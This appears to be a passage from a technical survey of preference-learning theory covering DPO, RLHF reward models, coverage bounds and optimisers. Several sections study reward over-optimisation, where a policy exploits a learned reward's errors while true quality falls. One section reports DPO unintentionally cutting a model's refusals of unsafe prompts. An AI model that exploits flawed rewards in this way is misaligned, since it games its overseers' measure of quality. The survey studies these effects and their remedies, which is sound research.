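Im and Li tested the theory on Anthropic's persona dataset, which contains statements that fit or contradict traits such as agreeableness or support for gun rights. They trained on 90% of each persona's statements and tested on the rest. Llama-3.1-8B embeddings of different personas had a large shared component, and the remaining components were nearly perpendicular to each other, as the cluster model assumes.

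They then fine-tuned whole models with DPO, using the AdamW optimiser and $\beta = 0.01$. The table gives their results for two of the models at the end of training.

| Personas | Mistral-7B test error | Mistral-7B training margin | Qwen3-8B test error | Qwen3-8B training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.99 | 0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
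| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

Test error is close to linear in the number of personas, with $R^2$ of 0.95 for Mistral, 0.99 for Qwen and 0.97 for Llama. This agrees with a bound proportional to $K$, and, encouragingly, the pattern appears when training changes every layer.

But Im and Li drew a different set of personas for each row, so some of the difference may come from how hard those personas are to learn. Every margin also grows more slowly when there are more personas. Qwen's margin falls to a third at eight personas, which suggests that the model had learned less about each one by the time training stopped. The experiments don't vary the number of examples per persona, so they don't test the logarithmic law either.

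### Lowering an unlikely response

DPO also lowers the probability of the dispreferred response, which raises the total probability of all other responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how a single update changes the probabilities of other responses. To a first approximation, the change is the product of three factors: how strongly the loss pushes on the training response's scores, how much the training example and the other example overlap in the network, and how a change in scores alters the probabilities on the other example.

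They found that DPO can move probability towards whichever response is already the likeliest, which they call the squeezing effect. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, explains why. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log \pi(y_l)$ changes the scores $z$ as follows:

$$z_l \leftarrow z_l - \eta(1-\pi_l), \qquad z_k \leftarrow z_k + \eta\,\pi_k \quad (k \ne l).$$

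Every other response's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows the effect of one step with $\eta = 1$ on four possible responses, first when the step lowers the least likely response and then when it lowers the most likely one.

| Response | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
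| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D's probability lowers it by less than one percentage point but raises A's by ten points, nearly all of which come from B and C. C loses more than a third of its probability, and C could be the response that people preferred. Pushing down A's probability raises the probability of all the other responses.

DPO raises one response while lowering the other, which prevents squeezing in Im and Li's one-token model. Both responses share one set of scores, so the terms in $\pi_k$ cancel. An update on a pair therefore changes only the scores of its two responses, and the preferred response always gains. With longer responses, the terms stop cancelling after the first word that differs, because the model then predicts the next words from two different contexts. Im and Li's equation for this case has extra terms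 that depend on the model's current probabilities, and they prove no guarantee for it.

DPO's weighting doesn't prevent the problem, because the weight $\sigma(-r)$ depends on how far the odds have moved since the start of training, not on how unlikely the dispreferred response already is. Every pair starts with a weight of 1/2. With Im and Li's $\beta$ of 0.01, the odds must grow by a factor of $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, before the weight falls to 1/4.

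Later papers mostly accept that squeezing occurs and debate what causes it and how to fix it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses to which the model already assigns low probability. It concludes that the unregulated gradient from these responses causes the problem, rather than preference optimisation itself.

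*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that the gradient from dispreferred responses makes errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most. Each step usually multiplies an error by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the curvature, but reversing the sign of the gradient changes this factor to $1 + \eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.01$, an error in a direction with $\lambda = 10$ grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps, while one with $\lambda = 0.1$ grows by 5%. The paper proposes sharpness-aware minimisation as a remedy, which favours parameters around which the loss is flat.

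*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains on new responses from the model at every iteration. In GRPO, the strength of an update varies from token to token. Scoring each token's influence can identify harmful tokens before the update.

### When the preferred response loses probability

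The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implied rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. In the summary example, suppose the probability of the better summary drops from 0.2 to 0.1 and that of the worse one from 0.3 to 0.03. The odds of the better summary over the worse one have increased fivefold, so the loss on the pair is lower. But the model now produces some other response 87% of the time. Under the exact reward that Li and colleagues assume for RLHF, expected reward would halve, so the RLHF objective would penalise this change.

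In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and show that the probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", for example, can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

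The "Yes" result is possible because full training also changes the prompt's embedding. An update moves the embedding along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors (their rows in $W$). Suppose these vectors are $(1, 0.2)$ for "No", $(1, 0)$ for "Never" and $(-1, 1)$ for "Yes". The difference between the first two is $(0, 0.2)$. Adding it to the embedding raises the score of "No" by 0.04 and the score of "Yes" by 0.2, and leaves "Never" unchanged. "No" gains on "Never", as the preference requires, but "Yes" gains five times as much as "No".

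For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden states, its internal representations of the text so far, over the tokens of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The first term reflects how much lowering the dispreferred response's probability also lowers the preferred response's, and the second reflects how much training on the preferred response raises its own probability. A high score therefore predicts displacement. A pair of refusals in nearly the same words would score high. Removing the pairs with high length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals.

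So overlap can help or harm. It helps when two cautious statements overlap, because the right answer for one carries over to another that nobody rated. It harms when a preferred refusal overlaps with a dispreferred one, because the reduction in probability meant for the dispreferred refusal also applies to the preferred one. A stability bound doesn't distinguish these cases, because the generalisation error stays small if refusals become rarer on both training prompts and new prompts.

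Squeezing and displacement are closely related, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space* treats them as one phenomenon, but they imply different things about where the probability goes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused most of the unsafe prompts before training, so its most likely response was usually a refusal, and squeezing alone would not obviously make it comply more often. The similarity of the paired responses also seems to matter.

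Im and Li offer a compatible explanation. If the same response is preferred in some examples and dispreferred in others from the same cluster, its probability moves in the same direction in both cases. The probabilities of the two responses in a pair can therefore rise or fall together.

DPO often makes the preferred response less likely, but not always. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) attributes to earlier work the stronger claim that this fall is inevitable. The argument is that the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals minus a KL divergence, which can't be positive. But that average covers everything the reference policy might write, and preferred responses are only part of it. In the summary example, the best policy lowers the average by 0.42 while raising the preferred summary's probability from 0.2 to 0.65.

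Changes in likelihood also have different consequences for different tasks. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) explains these changes through the information that training adds to the reference policy. Models became better at following open-ended instructions when this information was spread widely (high entropy), and more concentrated information helped them answer factual questions.

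### Implicit and explicit rewards on new data

The reward that a DPO policy implies can also rank responses that the policy didn't write. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin et al., 2024) compared this implicit reward with an explicit reward model. Both fitted the training data, but the implicit reward was worse at picking the preferred response on new data, especially when the distribution changed. Across five such changes, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

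Razin and colleagues propose a cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025): gradient updates tie the implicit reward more closely to the particular words of the training responses. The difference is easiest to see with the hidden states fixed. An explicit reward model scores a whole response by a linear function of its final hidden state $h$. After an update on one pair, the score of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes in proportion to

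$$\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle.$$

The rise in a response's score depends on its words only through the hidden states. If a paraphrase has nearly the same hidden states as the original, its score rises by nearly as much.

For the implicit reward, take one token $a$ of the preferred response and one token $\bar a$ of the new response. Let $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$ be the model's next-token probabilities at those two places. The contribution of this pair of tokens is the overlap of their hidden states multiplied by

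$$\mathbf{1}[\bar a = a] - \pi(\bar a) - \bar\pi(a) + \sum_v \pi(v)\,\bar\pi(v).$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives "helpful" and "useful" a probability of 0.4 each in both places, and a third word 0.2. If the preferred response contains "helpful", the factor is 0.56 for a new response with "helpful" and $-0.44$ for one with "useful". The update that rewards one word therefore penalises its synonym almost as strongly, even though the contexts are identical.

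An explicit reward model can avoid this without a separate scoring layer. Developers can ask a language model whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that the corresponding factor for a preferred training response then lies between 0 and 2. The factor is never negative, whatever words the new response uses, because the score is always the probability of the same token.

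The weakness matters most for iterative DPO, which uses a reward to label the policy's new responses and then trains on them. Lin and colleagues recommend an explicit reward model for the labelling. However, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that even with exact optimisation, either RLHF or DPO can produce the better policy, depending on how well the reward model and the policy can represent what they have to learn. With finite samples, a second gap appears between the two methods.

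## What changes when the reward is itself learned from preferences?

Li and colleagues' theorems assume that the optimiser has the exact reward of every response. In practice, preferences affect the policy only through a reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons. An optimiser that raises the learned reward also raises the probability of any response that the reward model overrates.

A reward model's mistake on a rare response can do a lot of harm. In the summary example, suppose one of the other responses is a flawed summary, which the reference policy writes 1% of the time. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it 3. The reward model is wrong by only 0.03 on average over the reference policy's responses. But with $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for the best policy multiplies the flawed summary's weight by $e^6 \approx 403$, which raises its probability from 1% to 64%.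 The good summary's probability is then 23%, compared with 65% under the true reward.

A better optimiser can't fix this, because the policy is already the exact optimum of the learned objective. The problem can occur even when the generalisation error is small. If the reward model makes the same mistake on every prompt, the policy scores equally well on training prompts and new ones, but both scores are equally misleading.

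### What comparisons reveal about the reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a reward that is a linear function of $d$ fixed features, with parameters $\theta^*$. The usual way of fitting the reward model, maximum likelihood, gives an estimate $\hat\theta$. With $n$ comparisons, for some constant $c$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

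$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i a_i^\top.$$

Here $a_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features in pair $i$. The left-hand side, $\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}$, is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences over the pairs that annotators compared. It can be tiny even when the estimate is badly wrong about a response that rarely appeared in those pairs.

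Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of comparisons above one, there are problems in which always choosing the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected gap of at least 0.1 between the true reward of the best response and that of the chosen one. For example, let responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare A with B thousands of times but C with B only once. C has a 50% chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, maximum likelihood scores C as high as the permitted range allows. If that score is higher than A's, which is about 1, the policy chooses C. The expected gap is therefore 0.5, and further comparisons of A with B don't reduce it.

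Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging each response by the lowest reward reasonably consistent with the data. After one comparison, C's reward could still be very low, so the policy chooses A. With pessimism, the gap shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ if the data cover the responses a good policy gives. Zhu and colleagues suggest that regularisation during policy training can serve the same purpose. The KL penalty is a crude substitute, though, because it depends on how much a response's probability has changed rather than on how well the comparisons determine its reward.

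Longer training doesn't help with this error. Nika and colleagues bound the gap in expected reward for log-linear policies trained on a learned linear reward. After $t$ steps of a variant of the natural policy gradient method, it is of order

$$\beta D + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^{t} + \frac{e^{-t}}{\beta},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence of the reward-maximising policy from the reference policy. Only the last two terms shrink as training continues. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the second term is about 0.1, however long the optimiser runs. If the true reward isn't linear in the features, the misfit adds a constant that more comparisons can't remove.

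For nonlinear rewards, such as those from the neural networks used in practice, Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a constant that remains even with unlimited data. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this constant. It came from assuming the worst case for the product of the label noise and the reward model's curvature. The noise averages to zero over many comparisons, so this product can shrink as the data grow. The new bound falls to zero as $n$ increases and doesn't limit the complexity of the reward functions, although they must be smooth and include the true one.

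The bound also requires the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ to be positive, where $\Sigma$ is now built from the reward model's gradients instead of fixed features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is vacuous otherwise, as it will be for a fully fine-tuned language model. Each comparison adds a rank-one matrix to $\Sigma$, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts gave at most about 1.2 million pairs, while a large reward model has billions of parameters. The condition is more realistic when developers train only a small final layer.

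Chen and colleagues tested a reward model with 84 parameters on a simulated running robot. After 100 samples, it predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Another 50 random samples raised this to 77%, while 50 samples chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. For a model this small, choosing the comparisons well helped much more than adding 50 at random.

### How reward errors grow as the policy moves

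Tang and colleagues allow the reward to be learned and the KL penalty to be estimated from samples. They compare the score that developers measure on $n$ prompts, with $k$ sampled responses to each, with the true population objective. For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{C}(\theta)\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}} + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big|\ell-\ell^{\tau}\big|}_{\text{KL clipping}}.$$

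Sampling error comes from using finitely many prompts and responses. The clipping error arises because developers often limit the log-ratio $\ell = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, so that a few extreme responses don't destabilise training. In the reward-shift error, $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution $D_{\text{train}}$ that supplied its training examples. The coverage coefficient multiplies the square root of $L$:

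$$\mathcal{C}(\theta) = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}.$$

$D_\theta$ is the distribution of prompts and responses under the trained policy, and the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far $D_\theta$ differs from $D_{\text{train}}$. In the proof, the reward model's average error under the trained policy is written as an average over the reward model's training distribution, with each response weighted by the ratio $D_\theta/D_{\text{train}}$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds this average by the product of a coefficient that depends only on the ratios and a term that depends only on the errors. Density-ratio coverage requires that coefficient to stay moderate.

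If the coefficient is 10 and the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1, the reward-shift term is 1, which is the whole range of rewards. A policy can have a coefficient of 10 simply by always giving one response that made up 1% of the reward model's training distribution.

Adding prompts can't shrink the reward-shift term. With InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts, one response to each, $\beta = 0.1$, $\tau = 5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term is about 0.04 and the reward-shift term is 1. Four times as many prompts would halve the sampling term to 0.02 but leave the reward-shift term at 1.

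For the policy that writes the flawed summary 64% of the time, the coefficient is 6.4 and the root-mean-square error is 0.3, which gives a bound of 1.93. The learned reward overstates the policy's true reward by 1.92. (These scores go above 1, but this step of the proof doesn't assume a limit of 1.) The bound is nearly exact here because optimisation has moved probability to the response that the reward model overrates.

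In other cases the bound is too pessimistic. A reward model that scores every response 0.1 too high also has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, but it leads to the same policy as the true reward, because only reward differences matter. Developers can't detect such a shift from preference labels, so they can't calculate $L$ from them.

The coefficient also grows very fast with $D$, the KL divergence of $D_\theta$ from $D_{\text{train}}$, because by Jensen's inequality it is at least $e^{D/2}$. A divergence of 10, which is only 0.1 per token over a 100-token response, makes the coefficient at least 148. With a coefficient that large, even a root-mean-square error of 0.01 allows a reward-shift error larger than the range of rewards.

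More data doesn't remove the clipping error either, but developers can choose the threshold $\tau$. Raising it increases the sampling term, but setting it low distorts the penalty. Tang and colleagues show that their bound is lowest when clipping affects a particular fraction of responses, about 4% in the InstructGPT example. This setting gives the tightest guarantee but doesn't necessarily produce the best policy.

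### A policy chosen by SGD

The bound above assumes that the policy was chosen before the prompts were drawn, but training uses the prompts to choose the policy. Tang and colleagues handle this with PAC-Bayes theory, which compares a distribution $Q$ over parameter settings that may depend on the data with a prior distribution $P$ that may not. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is added to the logarithm in the sampling term. If developers use the prompts to choose among 100 checkpoints fixed in advance, the divergence is at most $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, and the sampling term in the example rises from 0.04 to 0.05.

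To apply this to SGD, they approximate the late stage of training by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process:

$$d\theta_t = -H(\theta_t-\hat\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\Sigma_g^{1/2}\,dW_t.$$

The first term pulls the parameters back towards a local optimum $\hat\theta$, and the second adds noise from sampling the gradients, where $W_t$ is Brownian motion and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the noise. Eventually the parameters follow a Gaussian distribution around $\hat\theta$, and this distribution serves as $Q$.

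The approximation is local and requires the objective to be nearly quadratic around $\hat\theta$, with a curvature matrix $H$ whose eigenvalues all lie between two positive numbers $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$. The gradient noise must have a constant, positive definite covariance $\Sigma_g$ that commutes with $H$, which means that the two matrices share principal directions.

Li and colleagues' setting does not meet these conditions, because its objective is flat in the uncovered directions and the gradient noise disappears at the optimum.

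The resulting bound is also very weak for large models. With $d$ parameters, Tang and colleagues' formula gives a divergence of at least $\frac{d}{2}\log(h_{\max}/h_{\min})$, even with the most favourable prior. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, the divergence is at least 2.3 per parameter. Keeping the sampling term below 0.1 in the InstructGPT example limits the total divergence to about 32, so the model could have no more than 13 parameters. The special case describes how SGD could enter such a bound, but it doesn't explain why a language model trained with SGD generalises. The bound also still includes the reward-shift term, averaged over $Q$.

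### Which responses the data must cover

The coverage coefficient depends on the policy that training produces, which nobody knows in advance. A single-policy guarantee deals with this by requiring the data to cover only the good policy one hopes to match, while an all-policy guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training might produce. Barla and colleagues cite *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) on the all-policy condition. They measure coverage by summing $\pi(y \mid x)^2/\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ over responses and averaging the result, where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the compared responses.

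In the summary example, when the responses come from the reference policy, this quantity is 2.3 for the best policy under the true reward and 100 for a policy that always writes the flawed summary. DPO's guarantees depend on the largest such value, because its loss does not discourage the policy from settling on a response that rarely appears in the data.

Barla and colleagues add pessimism to DPO by training several copies of the model on separate parts of the data. They correct the copies' probabilities to a common scale, then take the lowest one for each response, so a response that only one copy overrates stays unlikely.

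Ordinary DPO's win rate against the initial model rose and then fell substantially over several epochs of training. The ensemble's win rate levelled off instead when the ensemble had enough copies.

The proof gives a single-policy guarantee, but only for a finite table of prompts and responses. Its bound on the gap grows with the square root of the number of prompts. The proof shows how to avoid overrated responses, but it doesn't explain how preferences on one prompt improve the answers to another.

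### Why fresh responses help

Another remedy is to collect comparisons of the responses that the policy currently writes. The reference policy writes the flawed summary so rarely that only 2% of random pairs would compare it with a different one. Once the policy writes it 64% of the time, that share would be 46%. Annotators would soon reject it, and the next update would correct the mistake.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this for DPO with log-linear policies. In each round, on-policy DPO samples a new batch of responses from the current policy, obtains preferences over them and updates the policy. If the batch is large enough, the update brings the policy closer to the target. Its responses then cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative.

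Their measure of coverage, $C$, compares how much the features vary under the target policy and under the sampling policy. It is never larger than the greatest density ratio between the two policies and can be much smaller. Let $R$ bound the distance from the starting parameters to the target. To get within $\epsilon$ of the target, the number of comparisons needed is of order

$$\frac{C}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ offline}, \qquad \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right\} \;\text{ on-policy}.$$

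The offline figure is a worst-case lower limit for any method that uses only the reference policy's responses. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 100,000 comparisons offline and about 3,700 on-policy, ignoring constants and the number of features. Both methods need a first batch of order $C$, because the first responses must come from the reference policy.

In an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Kim and colleagues used a reward model in place of human annotators. The table gives win rates, adjusted for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat responses.

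| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

Across five runs of a smaller summarisation task, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds. Offline DPO, trained on the first round's responses, levelled off early and declined after the first epoch.

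Fresh responses help only if the new labels are reliable. On-policy DPO converges to the preferences of the labeller, so if the labeller is a fixed reward model with a systematic error, the policy would learn that error.

Repeated rounds can also weaken the KL penalty if each round measures it from the previous round's policy. Kim and colleagues show that with exact updates, $K$ rounds have the same effect as multiplying the reward by $K$. In the original summary example, five rounds would raise the good summary's probability from 20% to 99.98%, while the optimum under the original objective is 65%. They found a small decline of this kind in REBEL, which measures the penalty from the previous round's policy. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

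### Over-optimisation in experiments

Over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by letting a "gold" reward model stand in for people. A proxy reward model learned from the gold model's preferences, and the policy was then optimised against the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

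$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. By this formula, a policy whose KL divergence is about 7.4 times the best value has lost its entire gain.

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, also over-optimised. It never changes the policy's parameters, so a flaw in gradient-based training can't be the whole cause. At a given KL divergence, best-of-$n$ had optimised and over-optimised more than reinforcement learning, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score,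 which is evidence that the penalty doesn't fully substitute for pessimism.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward, the 2022 curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length, so they partly generalised the wrong features to new responses.

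The 2022 experiments found no clear rule for how over-optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that, with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$.

Their theory gives every possible response an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The gain of any policy is then at most

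$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on $K$ holds because a policy close to the reference can't concentrate on the best responses. The limit on $M$ holds because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of them. With 1,000 relevant comparisons ($pM = 1{,}000$), the data limit is $3.9\sigma$. A thousand times as many comparisons raise it only to $5.4\sigma$. The useful KL budget also grows slowly, from about 8 to 15. Moving further from the reference policy than this budget brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

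To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues generated up to 300,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They optimised against these proxies by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reweighting the reference policy. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than rules with linear or square-root growth in the amount of data.

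This is much less hopeful than Zhu and colleagues' linear model, in which enough well-chosen comparisons determine the reward of every response because each comparison gives information about all responses with similar features. If rewards are independent, a comparison gives no information about responses that nobody compared, and preferences help on a new prompt only if some of the compared responses also suit it. A real reward model can transfer what it learns between similar responses, so the close fit doesn't establish that rewards are independent. It does suggest that additional comparisons brought rapidly diminishing returns in these experiments.

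## Do the guarantees hold for the optimisers used on language models?

Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for plain gradient steps, computed exactly, on a policy with fixed features. Developers of language models meet none of these conditions. Some of the differences require only a small change to the proof, but others leave no useful bound.

### Two open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and settings behind its models, so these models are easy to compare with the theory. Both *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) describe supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL). The table covers the last two stages for three of the smaller models. The Olmo team lists the 1,400 RL updates, and both teams list the single pass for DPO. The other update and pass counts follow from the remaining settings.

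| | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, DPO | Olmo 3 7B Think, RL | Tulu 3 8B, DPO | Tulu 3 8B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 260,000 pairs | 104,869 prompts | 271,409 pairs | 29,946 prompts |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$, decaying | $10^{-6}$, constant | $5\times10^{-7}$, decaying | $3\times10^{-7}$, decaying |
| Batch | 128 pairs | 64 prompts, 8 responses each | 128 pairs | 224 responses |
| Passes over the data | 1 | about 0.85 | 1 | up to 3.3 |
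| Updates | about 2,030 | 1,400 | about 2,120 | up to 1,790 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 5, divided by response length | none | 5, divided by response length | 0.05 |
| Clipping range | none | 0.8 to 1.272 | none | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The settings tables leave out the optimiser, but similar recipes use Adam or its variant AdamW. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) lists AdamW for DPO, and *AReaL-TIK* (2026) lists Adam for RL.

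These runs are very short by the standards of the theorems. For 104,869 prompts, the published bound for gradient ascent requires $n^2$ steps, or about 11 billion, while Olmo 3 took 1,400. Most of the runs also make at most about one pass over the data, so they have little opportunity to overfit after the first pass. Other developers do reuse their prompts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a run with about 20 passes over 7,500 problems.

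The RL stages come closer to satisfying one of Li and colleagues' assumptions than classic RLHF does. Tulu 3 uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. No reward model can then overrate the answer, but the reward no longer comes from preferences. Olmo 3 combines program checks with scores from a language model acting as judge.

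The training prompts are also not a random sample of what users send. Before training the 7B Think model, the Olmo team sampled eight responses to each prompt from the starting model and dropped the prompt if more than five were correct. A guarantee based on the remaining prompts covers only new prompts that would pass the same filter.

One finding does support the theorems' use of the number of prompts as the sample size. The Tulu team expanded a preference dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by adding more pairs for the same 64,000 prompts, and average performance stayed about the same. Adding new prompts improved it. The number of prompts therefore seems to matter more than the number of labels, as it does in Li and colleagues' bounds.

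Developers also choose their final model differently. Li and colleagues analyse the iterate with the smallest gradient, while the Tulu team evaluated the RL checkpoints every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on mathematics and instruction following. If developers compare 20 checkpoints on 1,000 fresh prompts, with scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that every measured score is within 0.064 of its population value with 99% probability. This guarantee holds for any optimiser, but it doesn't explain why any checkpoint was good. It also fails if developers have already used the same prompts for many earlier decisions.

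### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = b_1 m_{t-1} + (1-b_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = b_2 v_{t-1} + (1-b_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

All operations apply to each parameter separately. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. *AReaL-TIK* uses the common values $b_1 = 0.9$, $b_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

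On the first step the ratio is close to 1 or $-1$, so every parameter moves by about $\eta$ whatever the size of its gradient. With seven billion parameters and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the step has length about 0.08. A plain gradient step shrinks with the gradient, but an Adam step need not, so a run with a constant learning rate may keep moving around an optimum without settling.

Dividing by the gradient's size also breaks the argument that Hardt and colleagues used to compare two runs. Suppose a parameter's first gradient is $10^{-8}$ in one run and $-10^{-8}$ in the other. With the same learning rate, plain gradient ascent would separate the two values by $2\times10^{-14}$, while Adam would separate them by $10^{-6}$, 50 million times as much. Later steps usually amplify differences less because $v_t$ averages over many gradients, but a worst-case bound must still cover steps like this one.

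Adam can also end at a different optimum. Suppose a log-linear policy has one training prompt, whose two responses have a feature difference of $(1,2)$, and the best policy raises the log-odds by 3. Every gradient is a multiple of $(1,2)$, so gradient ascent moves in that direction and stops at $(0.6, 1.2)$. Adam rescales both coordinates of the gradient to the same size, so it moves along $(1,1)$ and, if it converges, stops at $(1,1)$.

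The policies trained by gradient ascent and Adam are both optimal on the training prompt. On a new prompt with a feature difference of $(2,-1)$, gradient ascent leaves the reference policy unchanged, but Adam multiplies the odds by 2.7. Adam's change improves the policy if the true reward has $\theta^* = (3,0)$, because the log-odds should then rise by 6, but makes it worse if $\theta^* = (0,1.5)$, because they should then fall by 1.5.

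Feature coverage would rule out the new prompt, which uses only an uncovered direction. Under that assumption the choice of optimum hardly matters, and Lemma 6 applies to any optimiser that reaches a small gradient while its parameters stay bounded. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) establish much of the small-gradient condition for Adam in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules*. They prove that with a large enough $b_2$, Adam gets close to a stationary point, and that it converges fully if the single-example gradients also vanish there, as they do in Li and colleagues' setting. Showing that the parameters stay bounded needs a new proof. Gradient ascent never moves further from $\theta^*$, but the example shows that Adam can drift in directions that the data don't constrain.

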